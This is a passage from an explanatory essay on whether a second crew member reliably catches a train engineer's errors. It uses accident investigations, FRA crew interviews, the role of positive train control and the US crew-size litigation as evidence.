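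A second driver adds little protection against an error like this, because both drivers get their permission to proceed from the same station master and neither can see a train that is still miles away in the dark. The crew of IC-62 had one clue of their own, because their train had taken a switch onto the other track. Someone who noticed could have stopped and asked why, but a second driver makes that more likely only if a change of track is unusual enough to seem wrong.

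The Tempi collision is weak evidence about how well drivers check each other. The automated route-setting was the more independent check, because it did not depend on the station master's memory. But he was able to bypass it, and a second person in the cab was a poor substitute.

### An engineer who could not see the signals

On a clear morning in June 2012, an eastbound Union Pacific freight train near Goodwell, Oklahoma, passed a flashing yellow signal, a steady yellow and finally a red, all at more than 60 mph, and hit another Union Pacific train head-on. The collision killed the eastbound train's engineer and conductor and the other train's engineer. The NTSB's *Head-On Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains Near Goodwell, Oklahoma* (2013) attributed the eastbound engineer's part in the collision to his eyesight, but he and his conductor had no known weakness in common.

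He had lived with eye disease for years, including glaucoma, and had failed the standard tests of visual sharpness and colour vision in 2009. Union Pacific still certified him, relying on a conversation with his optometrist and on its own unvalidated colour test. The optometrist's records showed that one eye was below the federal standard. A test in 2010 found severe red-blindness, so red, yellow and green signals would all have looked like shades of yellow to him. Twenty days before the collision, he had to be 20 feet away to read with his left eye what a person with normal sight can read at 200 feet.

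The conductor had nine years' experience and no known eye problem, so his sight could have made up for the engineer's. He had nearly five minutes between the first yellow signal and the collision to speak up or pull the emergency brake. The train went into emergency braking only about eight seconds before impact.

The NTSB thought it unlikely that an experienced conductor had seen all three signals and chosen to do nothing. It concluded that he was "disengaged from performing his duties" for reasons it could not determine. Fire had destroyed the cab, and investigators had no autopsy results, drug tests or data from his personal devices. Both men had worked irregular hours, but the NTSB could not establish whether either was tired.

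"Disengaged" describes what the conductor failed to do, but not why. He may have trusted the engineer to read the signals, which would be social loafing, or he may have been asleep or busy with something else. The engineer was awake and kept adjusting the throttle and dynamic brake to hold the train near its 70 mph limit, as he would have on a clear signal. An alerter could not have helped, because those adjustments would have kept resetting it.

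The NTSB also concluded that crew resource management would probably have improved the pair's coordination. This training, borrowed largely from aviation, teaches crews to communicate, watch each other's work and raise concerns. Union Pacific had not yet introduced it on that part of its network. That conclusion is hard to support because nobody knows why the conductor failed. The training might well help a conductor who trusts a colleague too much, but it would do little for one who has fallen asleep.

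Union Pacific required crew members who read a signal differently to obey the more restrictive reading. But this engineer could not read signals reliably, so the conductor was effectively the only person in the cab who could. The engineer had worked for nearly three years after failing the standard colour test, and his file showed no disciplinary action in the final year. Perhaps other conductors had been calling out colours he could not distinguish, which would also have hidden how much he needed their help. This is a guess, because no one investigated the trips that ended safely.

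### Present, but poorly placed to step in

In the accident at Waterfall, south of Sydney, on 31 January 2003, the second person was at the other end of the train when the driver had a heart attack. A foot pedal was supposed to trigger the brakes if the driver became incapacitated, but the weight of his legs kept it in position. The train entered a curve at 117 km/h, nearly twice the limit, and overturned. The driver and six passengers died.

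The guard was not a qualified driver, but he had access to an emergency brake. The official inquiry concluded that the guard had probably lost awareness of the train's speed shortly before the accident, perhaps in a microsleep (a lapse into sleep lasting seconds). It also found that the railway's culture put the driver so firmly in charge that a guard would find it difficult to intervene.

The guard at Waterfall was a more independent check than most conductors, since he had a different job and different training and worked at the opposite end of the train from the driver. Nothing obvious connects the driver's heart attack with the guard's lapse in attention, so Waterfall is the most plausible example among the seven accidents of two failures that coincided by chance. An independent check can still be a poor one, because a guard who rarely needs to think about speed may miss a large share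 of speeding trains, whatever has happened to the driver.

On 18 December 2017, an Amtrak train making the first passenger run on a rebuilt route entered a curve at DuPont at 78 mph, well over twice the limit, and derailed onto a motorway, killing three passengers. Both people in the cab were new to the route. The engineer had driven it only three times before and had lost track of how close the curve was. The conductor beside him was qualified for his job but was on board to learn the route, while the working conductor was with the passengers. The conductor in the cab told investigators that he had been looking at paperwork and looked up only as the train was leaving the rails.

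The NTSB blamed the engineer's error on inadequate training, both on the route and on a new type of locomotive. It also faulted the local transit authority for not protecting the curve while PTC was still out of use. The conductor was partly inattentive, but he might have missed the error even if he had been paying full attention. He was there to learn where the curve was, so he was poorly prepared to judge when the engineer should brake for it.

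### An engineer alone

The Chatsworth collision is the obvious argument for a second person in the cab. On 12 September 2008, the engineer of a Metrolink commuter train was alone in the cab while the conductor rode with the passengers. The engineer, who was sending text messages, passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people and, according to the TSB, prompted the law that made PTC compulsory.

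A conductor in that cab might have told the engineer to put the phone away, because one person's phone need not distract the other, whereas fatigue and bad information can affect both at once. But a conductor was present in a similar case six years earlier, at Clarendon, Texas, in 2002. The engineer of a coal train was using a cell phone when he should have been following the written limits on how far the train could go, and the collision that followed killed the other train's engineer. The NTSB attributed the collision to the phone call and to the "unexplained failure of the conductor" to make sure that the engineer complied.

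The Clarendon collision shows only that a second person can fail to deal with a distracted engineer, not that a conductor would have failed at Chatsworth. If conductors stopped half of engineers' phone calls, they would prevent many collisions, but some like Clarendon would still happen with a conductor in the cab.

### What changes when PTC is working

None of the four American trains among the seven had working PTC. The NTSB calculated that at Goodwell, PTC would have started to warn the crew half a mile after the first yellow signal and braked about 75 seconds later. The train would have stopped nearly a mile short of the red signal, regardless of what the engineer could see or what the conductor was doing. PTC is also meant to prevent overspeed derailments like the one at DuPont.

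The conductor may be the only backup for a tired engineer in the accidents that PTC does not reliably prevent. At Red Oak, where the engineer and conductor were both asleep, a signal allowed the coal train to continue, but only slowly enough to stop short of anything on the track. The NTSB listed among the causes the absence of a PTC system that could detect the rear of the train ahead. The systems in general use on American railroads still cannot do that reliably at low speed, so crews have to look out for stopped trains themselves.

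### Why these reports cannot give a miss rate

Suppose the engineers on each of two railroads make 1,000 dangerous mistakes. Conductors catch 950 of them on the first railroad and 500 on the second. If one uncaught mistake in fifty ends in a collision, the first railroad has one collision and the second has ten. The conductor failed in all eleven cases, so the accident reports won't show that conductors missed 5% of the engineers' mistakes on the first railroad and 50% on the second.

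Railroads differ in their number of collisions, but this doesn't show how well conductors catch engineers' mistakes unless we also know how many mistakes the engineers made. A railroad may have few collisions because its conductors are excellent, or because its engineers are careful, even if its conductors catch very little.

The Clarkston report includes a few successful checks. Another conductor told the NTSB that the same engineer had fallen asleep at the controls on several occasions, and that someone had to wake him for a signal or to sound the horn at a crossing. The engineer's lapse was the same on those trips, but the second person was awake and the train went on safely. Investigators heard about these episodes only because the engineer later had a collision while working with somebody else. The episodes show that a second person sometimes catches even a sleeping engineer, but we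 can't calculate a rate from one colleague's recollection of "several occasions".

Records of less serious incidents are a little better. The TSB listed ten occasions between 2005 and early February 2012 when a VIA train took a crossover or siding too fast. Two of those trains derailed, so a study of derailments alone would have left out the other eight. VIA normally has two qualified engineers in the cab, so in most of the ten cases, presumably neither caught the mistake in time. But the list still excludes every case in which the second engineer spoke up and the driver slowed down in time.

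Recording equipment can have the same bias. When the TSB examined Amtrak's Acela trains, their cab voice recorders kept only the latest 20 minutes. The system saved a recording automatically only after a severe impact or if the locomotive tilted by at least 20 degrees, so the recording of a warning that prevented an accident would normally be overwritten within 20 minutes.

Investigators tend to know less about the second person than about the first. An event recorder logs the engineer's throttle and brake movements, but its data don't show whether the conductor was watching the signals or asleep, unless the conductor pulled the emergency brake. This may be why findings about conductors so often include words like "unexplained" and "undetermined". The lack of data also makes it risky to classify each accident by how the two people failed together. There is good medical evidence of a shared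 condition at Clarkston and a strong circumstantial case for a shared expectation at Burlington, but any label for the conductor's failure at Goodwell would be speculation.

The seven accidents are well documented and differ in useful ways, but they are not a random sample, so the proportion with a common cause has no statistical meaning. They do show that fatigue, expectation and bad information can cause two or three qualified people to fail at the same time, and that long experience does not prevent this.

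Estimating how often this happens requires observing ordinary trips. After Goodwell, the NTSB pointed to an aviation programme in which trained observers, usually fellow pilots, ride in the cockpit on scheduled flights and record the problems crews meet and how they handle them. The results are confidential, and the airline does not punish pilots for what the observers see. The NTSB recommended that Union Pacific and its unions set up a similar programme. It also repeated an earlier recommendation that railroads regularly review cab recordings from normal operations. Those recordings would include mistakes the conductor caught as well as those both people missed.

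## What studies of crews at work found

Researchers working for the Federal Railroad Administration interviewed train crews and rode with some of them to learn about mistakes that were caught and so left out of accident reports. They used cognitive task analysis, a method in which psychologists ask experienced workers what they watch for, what they have to remember and what happened in particular incidents. The crews described many such mistakes, as well as habits that no rulebook mentions, but the method doesn't produce error rates.

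### Who took part

*Technology Implications of a Cognitive Task Analysis for Locomotive Engineers* (Roth and Multer, 2009) draws on visits to seven sites between February 2000 and September 2005. Roth and Multer first interviewed 11 engineers of Amtrak passenger trains, some at a simulator training centre in Delaware and some while riding in the cab. They then visited five sites where railroads were trying out early forms of PTC, and spoke to engineers and, at some sites, to instructors or conductors. They list the occupations of the people they met at those five sites, but not how many there were.

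Rosenhand, Roth and Multer (2012), in *Cognitive and Collaborative Demands of Freight Conductor Activities*, studied the conductor's job through interviews and visits to rail yards between January 2009 and April 2010. The 17 core participants were five freight conductors, three engineers, and nine instructors and safety staff. Two of the five conductors were also state legislative directors for their union, which had a stake in keeping conductors on trains. The researchers found interviewees through both railroad managers and union officials, but the sample was small and not random.

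*Teamwork in Railroad Operations and Implications for New Technology* (Roth, Rosenhand and Multer, 2020) combined these findings with two earlier studies of dispatchers and track workers. Its conclusions about train crews come from the same interviews, so they do not independently confirm the earlier findings.

### Mistakes that one person caught

Roth and Multer describe one of the clearest cases of a crew member catching a colleague's mistake. A conductor on a train in a yard told the engineer that the signal allowed them to proceed at restricted speed, when it required them to stop. The more experienced engineer knew that yards don't have the signal the conductor had named, so he questioned the call and discovered the error. A colleague with the same gap in experience would probably have accepted the call.

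Knowledge also helped a conductor who told Rosenhand and colleagues about checking the weight of loaded grain trains. The paperwork gave a maximum speed for the type of train without accounting for weight, and a full grain train was often too heavy to run that fast. The conductor also compared the axle count with the paperwork, because a mismatch could mean a missing or extra car. The engineer has a copy of the same documents, so a second person who only reread them would have found nothing wrong.

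Conductors said they were especially useful to engineers who were new to a line. "It's almost like I'm doing both jobs," one said. An experienced conductor working with such an engineer gets out the track maps and warns of curves, hills and crossings early enough for the engineer to brake. The conductor in the cab at DuPont could not have done this, because he was learning the route too.

Some conductors also confirmed that from their side of the cab they could sometimes see a signal, a trespasser or an obstruction before the engineer could. That advantage depends on the second person being in the cab, which the Federal Railroad Administration's crew-size rule does not require. The rule requires the second person to travel with the train and be able to communicate directly with the engineer.

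Other catches needed no special knowledge or viewpoint. One crew saw a car going over a crossing ahead and thought it would get clear in time. Then the conductor noticed the car's reversing lights were on. The train still hit the car, but the warning came early enough to slow the train first. Any second person still watching the car might have noticed the lights.

A radio channel can also supply the missing information. Roth and Multer describe a dispatcher who wrongly assured an engineer that his track was protected. The engineer then overheard the dispatcher giving another train permission to cross it, and called in to prevent a possible collision. He caught the error because the second message contradicted the first. A conductor in the same cab would also have heard both messages.

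A colleague with the same knowledge and the same view can still catch lapses that affect one person at a time, such as forgetting a speed restriction during a distracting conversation. Conductors give engineers many reminders that guard against such lapses. The catches in the yard and on the grain trains are better evidence of an independent check, because one person had a reason to doubt information that the other might have accepted.

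### A joint cognitive system

Rosenhand and colleagues concluded that the engineer and conductor work as a "joint cognitive system", a term from the researchers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel. It means that the two notice, remember and decide things as a team, so studying either alone would miss much of how they run the train. The conductor handles the radio and the paperwork so that the engineer can concentrate on driving. Each fills gaps in the other's knowledge, and they make some decisions together.

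One conductor gave the example of a yellow signal followed by two road crossings and then another signal, hidden around a curve. The hidden signal is almost certainly red. A short enough train can wait between the crossings, but a longer one would block one of them and might do better to stop at the yellow. The engineer and conductor have to work this out together from the train's length, the layout of the line and the probable reason for the stop, so neither is checking the other's finished answer.

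Crew members need a shared understanding of the trip to work together well. They start with a briefing, where they go through the paperwork, discuss any rule changes and tell each other how well they know the line. Before difficult tasks, they update that understanding in what crews call a "rolling" job briefing. Roth and colleagues call the result "common ground" and argue that it reduces misunderstandings and helps each person see when the other needs help.

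Common ground can also make crew members more likely to make the same error, because good communication spreads their mistakes along with their correct information. Roth and Multer found that engineers' expectations guide where they look, so an engineer who has not been told about a work zone may overlook the sign for it. If the briefing has left the conductor with the same expectation, the conductor may overlook the sign too. At Burlington, a colleague's remark about a passenger in a wheelchair probably helped give three engineers the same wrong idea of their route.

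The claim that crews work as a joint cognitive system is therefore well supported, but it isn't evidence that crew members check each other independently. If anything, it suggests that they don't, because a good conductor talks with the engineer throughout the trip, and an independent checker would form a judgement without hearing the engineer's.

That doesn't make the conductor less valuable, because much of the conductor's help prevents errors instead of catching them. Suppose an engineer working alone would miss 1% of signals, and a conductor's reminders and help with the radio cut that to 0.5%. If the conductor then overlooks 60% of the signals the engineer still misses, the crew miss 0.3% of signals. A silent observer who caught 70% of the unaided engineer's misses would achieve the same result. The conditional miss rates are 60% and 30%, so judging the two by that measure alone would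 make the conductor look twice as bad. (These figures are for illustration, since nobody has measured how much a conductor's help lowers an engineer's error rate.)

Conversation may also prevent errors caused by fatigue. Crews stressed that they keep each other awake on long, monotonous trips. When Roth and Multer did their research, Amtrak let an engineer drive alone on some runs of six hours or less in the Northeast, but required two people in the cab if three or more hours fell between midnight and 6 a.m. The rule added a second person on the trips when both were most likely to be sleepy, which makes sense if company keeps people awake, though it did not at Clarkston.

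### Too busy to check, or too junior to speak

The conductor's other duties can interfere with watching the engineer. One conductor gave Rosenhand and colleagues the example of a dispatcher calling as the train approaches a siding at 60 mph, when the crew already has signals to prepare to stop. The conductor has to write down the dispatcher's instructions, read them back over the noise of the horn, pass them to the engineer and fill in a log, while also making sure the engineer is slowing down.

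Experienced conductors learn to handle a radio call while following the signals, but new ones may concentrate so hard on the dispatcher's message that they stop doing so. Their attention is then weakest when the engineer may need a reminder to brake. A conductor who takes the radio call helps the engineer avoid errors, but is less likely to notice any the engineer does make.

A conductor who does notice a problem may hesitate to say so. Several conductors told the researchers that as new employees they had felt intimidated by veteran engineers. Others had been reluctant to pull the emergency brake on a speeding train because it might seem to undermine the engineer. One experienced conductor said, "I'm going to reach over and pull it myself," but thought a younger colleague might wait until it was too late for fear of what the engineer would say.

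Waiting is especially dangerous on a steep mountain grade, where a heavy train gains speed quickly. Conductors said crews there must make an emergency stop if the train goes 5 mph over the limit. One thought an extra 30 seconds could make the difference between a safe stop and a derailment.

This makes it hard to decide whom to pair. Conductors and trainers estimated that becoming an expert conductor takes up to five years, and Rosenhand and colleagues recommend pairing less experienced people with more experienced ones. Such pairs are less likely to share gaps in knowledge, but a novice is the least likely to challenge a veteran, so a novice conductor protects the engineer less than the engineer protects the conductor.

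The researchers recognised this conflict and recommended crew resource management, the communication training that Union Pacific had not yet introduced on the line through Goodwell. *Design, Development, and Evaluation of a Crew Resource Management* (2025) reports that freight railroads still had not adopted it consistently.

### Watching the screen or the track

PTC changes what both people look at. At four of the five sites where railroads were testing it, engineers told Roth and Multer that they had to watch the display closely, at least at first, and so spent less time looking outside. The systems required trains to start braking earlier than the engineers were used to. Braking too late triggered an automatic stop, which delayed the train and had to be explained in writing.

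One system Amtrak was using displayed a 30-second countdown before an automatic stop. An engineer explained that if he braked enough to hold the countdown at 27 seconds, he would slow to the new speed about three-quarters of a mile too early, but holding it at one or two seconds would put him within about 500 feet of the right place. Engineers therefore learned to run close to the limit and had to watch the numbers most carefully as they approached a speed restriction.

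These observations are more than twenty years old, and Roth and Multer warned that railroads had already redesigned some of the systems. The display also took less of the engineers' attention as they gained experience. The problem remains plausible, though, because any display that shows how close the train is to an automatic stop gives the engineer a reason to look at it.

A conductor looking out of the window becomes more useful at those moments. But Roth and colleagues are concerned that, depending on where the railroad puts the PTC display, the conductor may not be able to see it. The engineer may then have information that the conductor lacks, which would make it harder for the conductor to check the engineer's decisions.

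A conductor without a screen can't check the countdown, but has more reason to look at the road crossing ahead. Giving the conductor a screen would make that check possible, but both people might then watch the same display and trust the same data. It is still unclear which arrangement catches more errors. Rosenhand and colleagues recommended simulator studies of how PTC displays affect teamwork. Until those are done, the safest arrangement is probably to let both people see the display and make one of them responsible for looking outside.

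Crews may also come to depend on PTC to catch their mistakes. Roth and Multer recommended that crews continue to run some trains with the system switched off so that they could still drive safely if it failed, though those trains would lose its protection. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Inform Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2013) makes the more general point that new technology changes which errors people make. An engineer with PTC is less likely to run past a red signal, but the crew can now make mistakes when entering data and acknowledging messages.

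### What PTC leaves to the conductor

Rosenhand and colleagues compared the conductor's work with what designers expected PTC to do. PTC would take over reminders about signals, work zones and speed limits, and would brake the train if the engineer didn't. It would not detect trespassers or cars on crossings, make up for an engineer's unfamiliarity with the line, help decide where to stop, deal with breakdowns or keep the engineer awake. The Federal Railroad Administration paid for the study and published it with a notice that the findings did not necessarily reflect the government's views.

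The table adds some of the errors from the accident investigations to this comparison.

| Error or hazard | Conductor | PTC, when working |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer misreads a red signal | Can catch it if awake and watching | Brakes the train |
| Both people fall asleep before a red signal | No help | Brakes the train |
| Engineer approaches a curve too fast | Can catch it if familiar with the line | Brakes the train |
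| Car stops on a road crossing | May see it before the engineer | Does not detect it |
| Engineer doesn't know where to stop without blocking a crossing | Can advise | Gives no advice |
| Paperwork understates the train's weight | May notice that something is wrong | May start braking too late |

Of the conductor's duties, positive train control (PTC) overlaps most with checking the engineer. The conductor is still needed mainly to look for outside hazards, share knowledge and deal with the unexpected. That work may justify keeping a second person even if PTC is the better check on signals and speed.

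### Why PTC is more independent

PTC is a more independent check than the conductor because most of what makes an engineer miss a signal doesn't affect it. It will stop a train whose crew are asleep, and it doesn't become less reliable after a long run of green signals. It also applies the brakes itself, so a junior employee doesn't have to decide whether to challenge a senior one.

An automated system's mistakes tend to come from different sources than the crew's. One system that Roth and Multer studied read each signal only when the train reached it. After a train passed a yellow signal, the system required it to prepare to stop at the next one, even if the engineer could see that the next signal had since turned green. Engineers learned to slow down before the yellow in the hope that it would clear first. The engineer had better information than the system, and the system's mistake delayed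 the train without putting it in danger.

Wrong data, such as a false train weight, are more dangerous because they can mislead PTC and the crew at the same time. A conductor who checks the axle count might find an extra car that the recorded weight leaves out. The conductor is then checking both the engineer and the automation, using evidence that didn't come from the computer.

Temporary speed restrictions can fail in a similar way. The crew's printed bulletins and the data sent to PTC usually both come from the railroad's dispatching system. If someone forgets to enter a restriction there, it will be missing from the engineer's copy, the conductor's copy and the screen. A sign beside the track may be the only clue left. But crews told Roth and Multer that signs are sometimes missing, vandalised or hidden by plants, and people who aren't expecting a restriction are less likely to notice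 one. For this error, all three checks could have a conditional miss rate close to 100%.

PTC also has to be working. Federal rules require railroads to report three types of failure. An initialization failure means the system did not start properly for a trip. A cut-out means the system disengaged, or someone disengaged it, where it should have been active. A malfunction means some part of the system failed to do its job. The crew will normally know about an initialization failure or a cut-out and can drive more cautiously. A malfunction that gives no warning is worse, because the crew may keep relying on a check that is no longer there.

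Even an accurate count of PTC failures would not show how many human errors PTC fails to stop. If PTC is out of service on 1% of trips and engineers make mistakes at the same rate on all trips, 1% of their mistakes will happen without its protection. If engineers who are used to its warnings make three times as many mistakes without them, the figure rises to about 3%. If they are more careful on those trips, it falls below 1%. A railroad would have to compare crew errors on trips with and without PTC to find out which is happening.

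PTC is probably the better check on the errors it covers, even in the less favourable case. But this judgement is based on how the system works, not on a count of errors that both PTC and a crew missed.

### From stories to rates

The interviews have the opposite bias to accident reports, because people can remember mistakes they caught but not harmless mistakes that nobody noticed. A conductor who recalls catching 20 of the engineer's mistakes might have missed one other, or 100. The conditional miss rate would be about 5% in the first case and 83% in the second, but the conductor's account could be the same in both.

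Riding with crews doesn't solve this, because serious errors are so rare that researchers would have to observe a very large number of trips to see enough of them. Crews may also be more careful with a researcher in the cab. Rosenhand and colleagues suggested that future studies use eye-tracking and video recordings, which would at least show whether the conductor was looking at the signal when the engineer missed it.

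PTC could allow a better estimate of conductors' conditional miss rate. When it brakes a train that is about to pass a red signal, neither the engineer nor the conductor has acted soon enough, unless the system is wrong. Cab recordings could show how often the conductor spoke up first and the engineer then braked. If conductors corrected 70 such errors on a group of trips and PTC had to correct another 30, the conductors' conditional miss rate would be 30%.

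That number would still need careful interpretation. Some engineers deliberately brake as late as PTC allows, so an automatic stop may result from a misjudged attempt to save time. A conductor who sees the countdown start may also wait for the system to act, and so appear to have missed an error they might have caught without PTC.

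## What accident statistics and the crew-size dispute show

If trains with one person aboard had more accidents than similar trains with two, that would be good evidence that the second person prevents some accidents. American regulators and railroads have argued about this comparison since 2013, when an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in a Quebec town. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person rule in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 and adopted a different version in 2024. Two federal appeals courts have reviewed the agency's reasons. Nobody produced reliable figures on whether one-person crews are less safe, so the dispute has largely been about what to do without such figures.

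### Three decisions on nearly the same evidence

When the agency made its first proposal, it admitted it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on which crew size was safer. It had not collected enough information, and accident reports generally did not discuss crew size. According to the dissenting judge in the later Eleventh Circuit case, the agency relied mainly on two derailments and six research reports. One report described the engineer and conductor as a "joint cognitive system". Rosenhand and colleagues also used that description after interviewing crews.

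In 2019, the agency withdrew the proposal because its accident data did not establish that one-person operations were less safe. It added that one-person crews might have contributed to the railroads' improving safety record. The agency also tried to use the withdrawal to override state laws that set a minimum crew size.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the withdrawal in 2021. The judges reasoned that the agency had in effect approved one-person crews nationwide by overriding the state laws, and that a lack of data could not justify that either. They also faulted the agency for not addressing the safety concerns most commenters had raised.

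The Federal Railroad Administration started again in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of which supported a two-person rule. It went back to the same research reports, which it now thought it had undervalued, and added some recent industry trends. It still described the rule's benefits only in words because it lacked the data to put a dollar value on them.

The burden of proof shifted between 2016 and 2024, although the evidence about error-checking barely changed. In 2019, the Federal Railroad Administration would not require a second person without proof that one-person crews were less safe. Under its 2024 rule, a large railroad that wants to run a train with one person must show that this is at least as safe as using two.

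### Two oil-train accidents

The 2016 proposal relied heavily on accidents at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and Casselton, North Dakota. Neither accident shows how well a second person catches an engineer's mistakes.

At Lac-Mégantic in July 2013, an engineer working alone parked his train overnight on a slope above the town without setting enough hand brakes. The train rolled away with nobody aboard, and its tank cars of crude oil derailed and exploded. The accident killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to evacuate. A second person might have set more brakes or questioned whether there were enough, but the Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident. When the American agency withdrew its crew-size proposal in 2019, it attributed the accident to the engineer's failure to follow the rules rather than to the one-person crew.

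The engineer was working alone, so the accident can't show whether a colleague would have caught the error. A conductor who had learned the same bad habits might have agreed that the brakes would hold. Checking a parked train is also much easier than checking the approach to a red signal, because nobody has to act within seconds.

At Casselton, in December 2013, a crude-oil train hit the wreckage of a grain train that had just derailed. One train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three. The agency credited crew members with "heroic actions" that kept the oil fire from getting out of control, and argued that one person could not have done as much. In 2019, it decided that one person with a well-planned emergency procedure could have managed the same response. Whichever view is right, the crew members helped after the collision, so the accident shows how extra people can help in an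 emergency but not whether a second person watching the signals makes a train safer.

### The Eleventh Circuit's decision

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the 2024 rule, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. The judges had to decide whether the agency had acted reasonably, not whether two people are safer than one. The majority found four reasonable grounds for the rule:

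- Trains were getting longer and the rate of accidents caused by human error was rising, so the agency had reason to be cautious about smaller crews.
- Research on the mental demands of crews' work, including how engineers and conductors cooperate, raised concerns about one-person operation.
- PTC was fairly new, had outages and malfunctions, and did not perform eight of the conductor's safety functions.
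- Members of the public and railroad workers gave first-hand accounts of accidents that two people had prevented by working together.

In her dissent, Judge Branch replied that the agency had not connected any of this to crew size. She wrote that the research reports did not link crew size to accidents, and that the agency never explained why reports it had found inadequate in 2019 were now sufficient. Its evidence that trains were getting longer came from a 2019 study of data from 2008 to 2017, and its concern about new technology came from a 2009 report. The rule did not identify any accident caused by a train having one person instead of two. She also objected that the agency had left the second person's wages out of its cost estimate.

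The majority answered that a safety regulator does not have to wait for enough one-person trains to crash before it acts. That is a good reason for a court to let the rule stand, but it is not evidence that the rule prevents accidents. Branch is right that nobody had linked crew size to accident rates, but she goes too far in denying that the research showed any concrete safety risk. Rosenhand and colleagues interviewed crews who described specific errors that a second person had caught, although nobody could count the errors that both people missed.

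The rise in human error is the weakest of the four grounds as evidence for a second person. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by 41% between 2013 and 2022, from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles. But all parties in the case agreed that the largest railroads run their main-line trains with at least two people, so much of this rise presumably happened with a second person aboard. Engineers may have made more mistakes, or conductors may have caught fewer of them. The trend is a reason to want a better check, but it doesn't show that a conductor provides it.

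Much of the other evidence concerned work that has little to do with checking the engineer.

| Evidence cited for a second person | What the second person does | Is this a check on the engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| Very long trains | Sets hand brakes and deals with faults | No |
| A child on the track who ignored the horn and bell | Runs to the front of the locomotive to warn the child | No, the engineer had already seen the child |
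| An ambulance waiting at a blocked crossing | Helps to open the crossing | No |
| An engineer who collapses | Applies the emergency brake and gives first aid | Yes, but an alerter can also stop the train |
| A tired engineer | Talks to the engineer and gives reminders | Yes, if the second person is more alert |
| Interviews with crews | Questions misread signals and wrong paperwork | Yes, but the miss rate is unknown |

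The agency's most specific prediction was that the rule would reduce the chance of an accident in which a lone engineer becomes unresponsive and nothing stops the train. The agency acknowledged that such an accident might not have happened yet. Alerters are designed for this emergency, and the rule requires them on freight trains with one-person crews, including trains that never exceed 25 mph, which earlier rules exempted. The example therefore supports fitting alerters at least as strongly as it supports keeping conductors.

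### Comparing one-person and two-person railroads

Railroads commissioned two consulting firms, Oliver Wyman and ICF, to compare one- and two-person operation. The railroads stood to save the second person's wages, so the methods deserve close examination. The Eleventh Circuit majority found that the railroads had not pointed to any evidence affirmatively showing that crew size has no effect on safety.

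Railroads do not assign one-person crews at random, which complicates any such comparison. In the United States, one-person freight crews work mainly on small railroads, whose operations the Federal Railroad Administration describes as generally less complex than those of the largest companies. This difference in complexity could hide a real benefit from the second person.

As an invented example, suppose one-person trains have 50% more accidents per mile than two-person trains on every kind of line. Their rates are 1.5 and 1 per million miles on easy lines, and 6 and 4 on difficult lines. If one-person trains run 95% of their miles on easy lines, their overall rate is about 1.7. If two-person trains run 80% of theirs on difficult lines, their overall rate is 3.4. One-person trains then appear about twice as safe, even though removing the second person makes any given trip more dangerous.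 The comparison could also make one-person trains look more dangerous than they are, for instance if small railroads have worse track.

Large railroads opposing the rule also pointed to operations in other countries. Lone drivers are common on European freight trains, but those trains are much shorter than American ones and have different signalling and automatic protection. A good safety record there shows that one-person operation can be safe under those conditions, but not what would happen if an American railroad took the conductor off a train nearly three miles long.

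Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing the same line before and after a change in crew size, but they would have too few accidents to study. If one-person crews had a human-factor accident rate 20% above the 2022 rate, researchers would need about 155 million train miles of one-person operation to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, even if they knew the two-person rate exactly.

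That calculation covers every accident attributed to human factors, and narrower categories are much rarer. In 2022, the agency attributed only 0.07 main-track accidents per million train miles to human errors in handling the train or arranging its cars. Detecting a 20% increase in that rate would take about 3 billion train miles. The agency's figures imply that American trains ran roughly 700 million miles in 2013, so every train in the country would have to run with one person for more than four years.

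The annual totals in that category also vary widely. There were 28 such accidents in 2013 and between 36 and 77 a year from 2018 to 2022. (The largest increase is therefore 175%, not the 75% stated in the rule.) The totals are so small and variable that the agency's 2019 finding of no difference in its data was to be expected whether or not the second person helped.

### Who was in the cab?

A more basic flaw in accident records is that they can show a multi-person crew when the engineer was alone in the cab. In May 2015, Amtrak train 188 entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people. The engineer was alone in the cab while the rest of the crew were with the passengers. The federal accident form recorded how many crew members were on the train but not how many were in the controlling cab, the one from which the engineer drives, so a researcher using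 the form would have counted train 188 as having a multi-person crew.

In 2016, the NTSB recommended that the agency add the number of people in the controlling cab to the form and use the data to judge whether crew-size rules were adequate. It is unclear whether the agency did so. The Eleventh Circuit discussed the recommendation at length in 2026 without mentioning any change to the form.

Even a corrected form would cover only accidents, and comparing accident rates also requires the miles run with one and with two people in the cab. Suppose the new forms showed that 90 of 100 accidents involved two people in the cab and 10 involved one. If trains with one person in the cab ran 5% of all miles, their accident rate would be about twice that of the other trains. If they ran 20%, their rate would be less than half that of the others. Railroads would therefore also have to report how many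 people were in the cab on trips without accidents.

The majority doubted that the recommendation was strictly relevant, because the rule does not appear to require two people in the controlling cab. This fairly answers the railroads' legal argument, but it also shows that the rule is only partly about catching errors, since a conductor riding in another locomotive would have difficulty noticing that the engineer has misread a signal.

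### What a perfect comparison would leave out

Suppose researchers overcame all of this and found that two-person trains have 40% as many accidents caused by engineers' mistakes as otherwise identical one-person trains. At least three different crews would fit the result:

| Effect on the engineer's own error rate | Share of errors the second person misses | Accidents compared with one-person trains |
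|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Halved by the second person's help | 80% | 40% |
| Doubled because the engineer relies on a backup | 20% | 40% |

The accident rate doesn't show how often the engineer makes errors or how often the second person misses them. A regulator deciding whether to keep conductors may need to know only the total effect on safety, but someone trying to improve the conductor's check needs to know the two rates separately.

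Determining whether the check is independent requires comparing how often the conductor misses a signal when the engineer has also missed it with how often the conductor normally misses signals. Accident statistics don't include the normal rate, because nobody records whether the conductor noticed the signals that the engineer handled correctly.

### The petitions and the bill in 2026

The 2024 rule may eventually produce some better data, because railroads that receive special approval for one-person crews must report safety and operating data from them every year. The largest railroads, and some smaller ones, need this approval. They must submit a risk assessment, and the agency will approve the operation only if it would be "as safe or safer" than one with two people. Small railroads can keep established one-person operations by notifying the agency and meeting certain conditions. The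 last of these conditions took effect on 9 June 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

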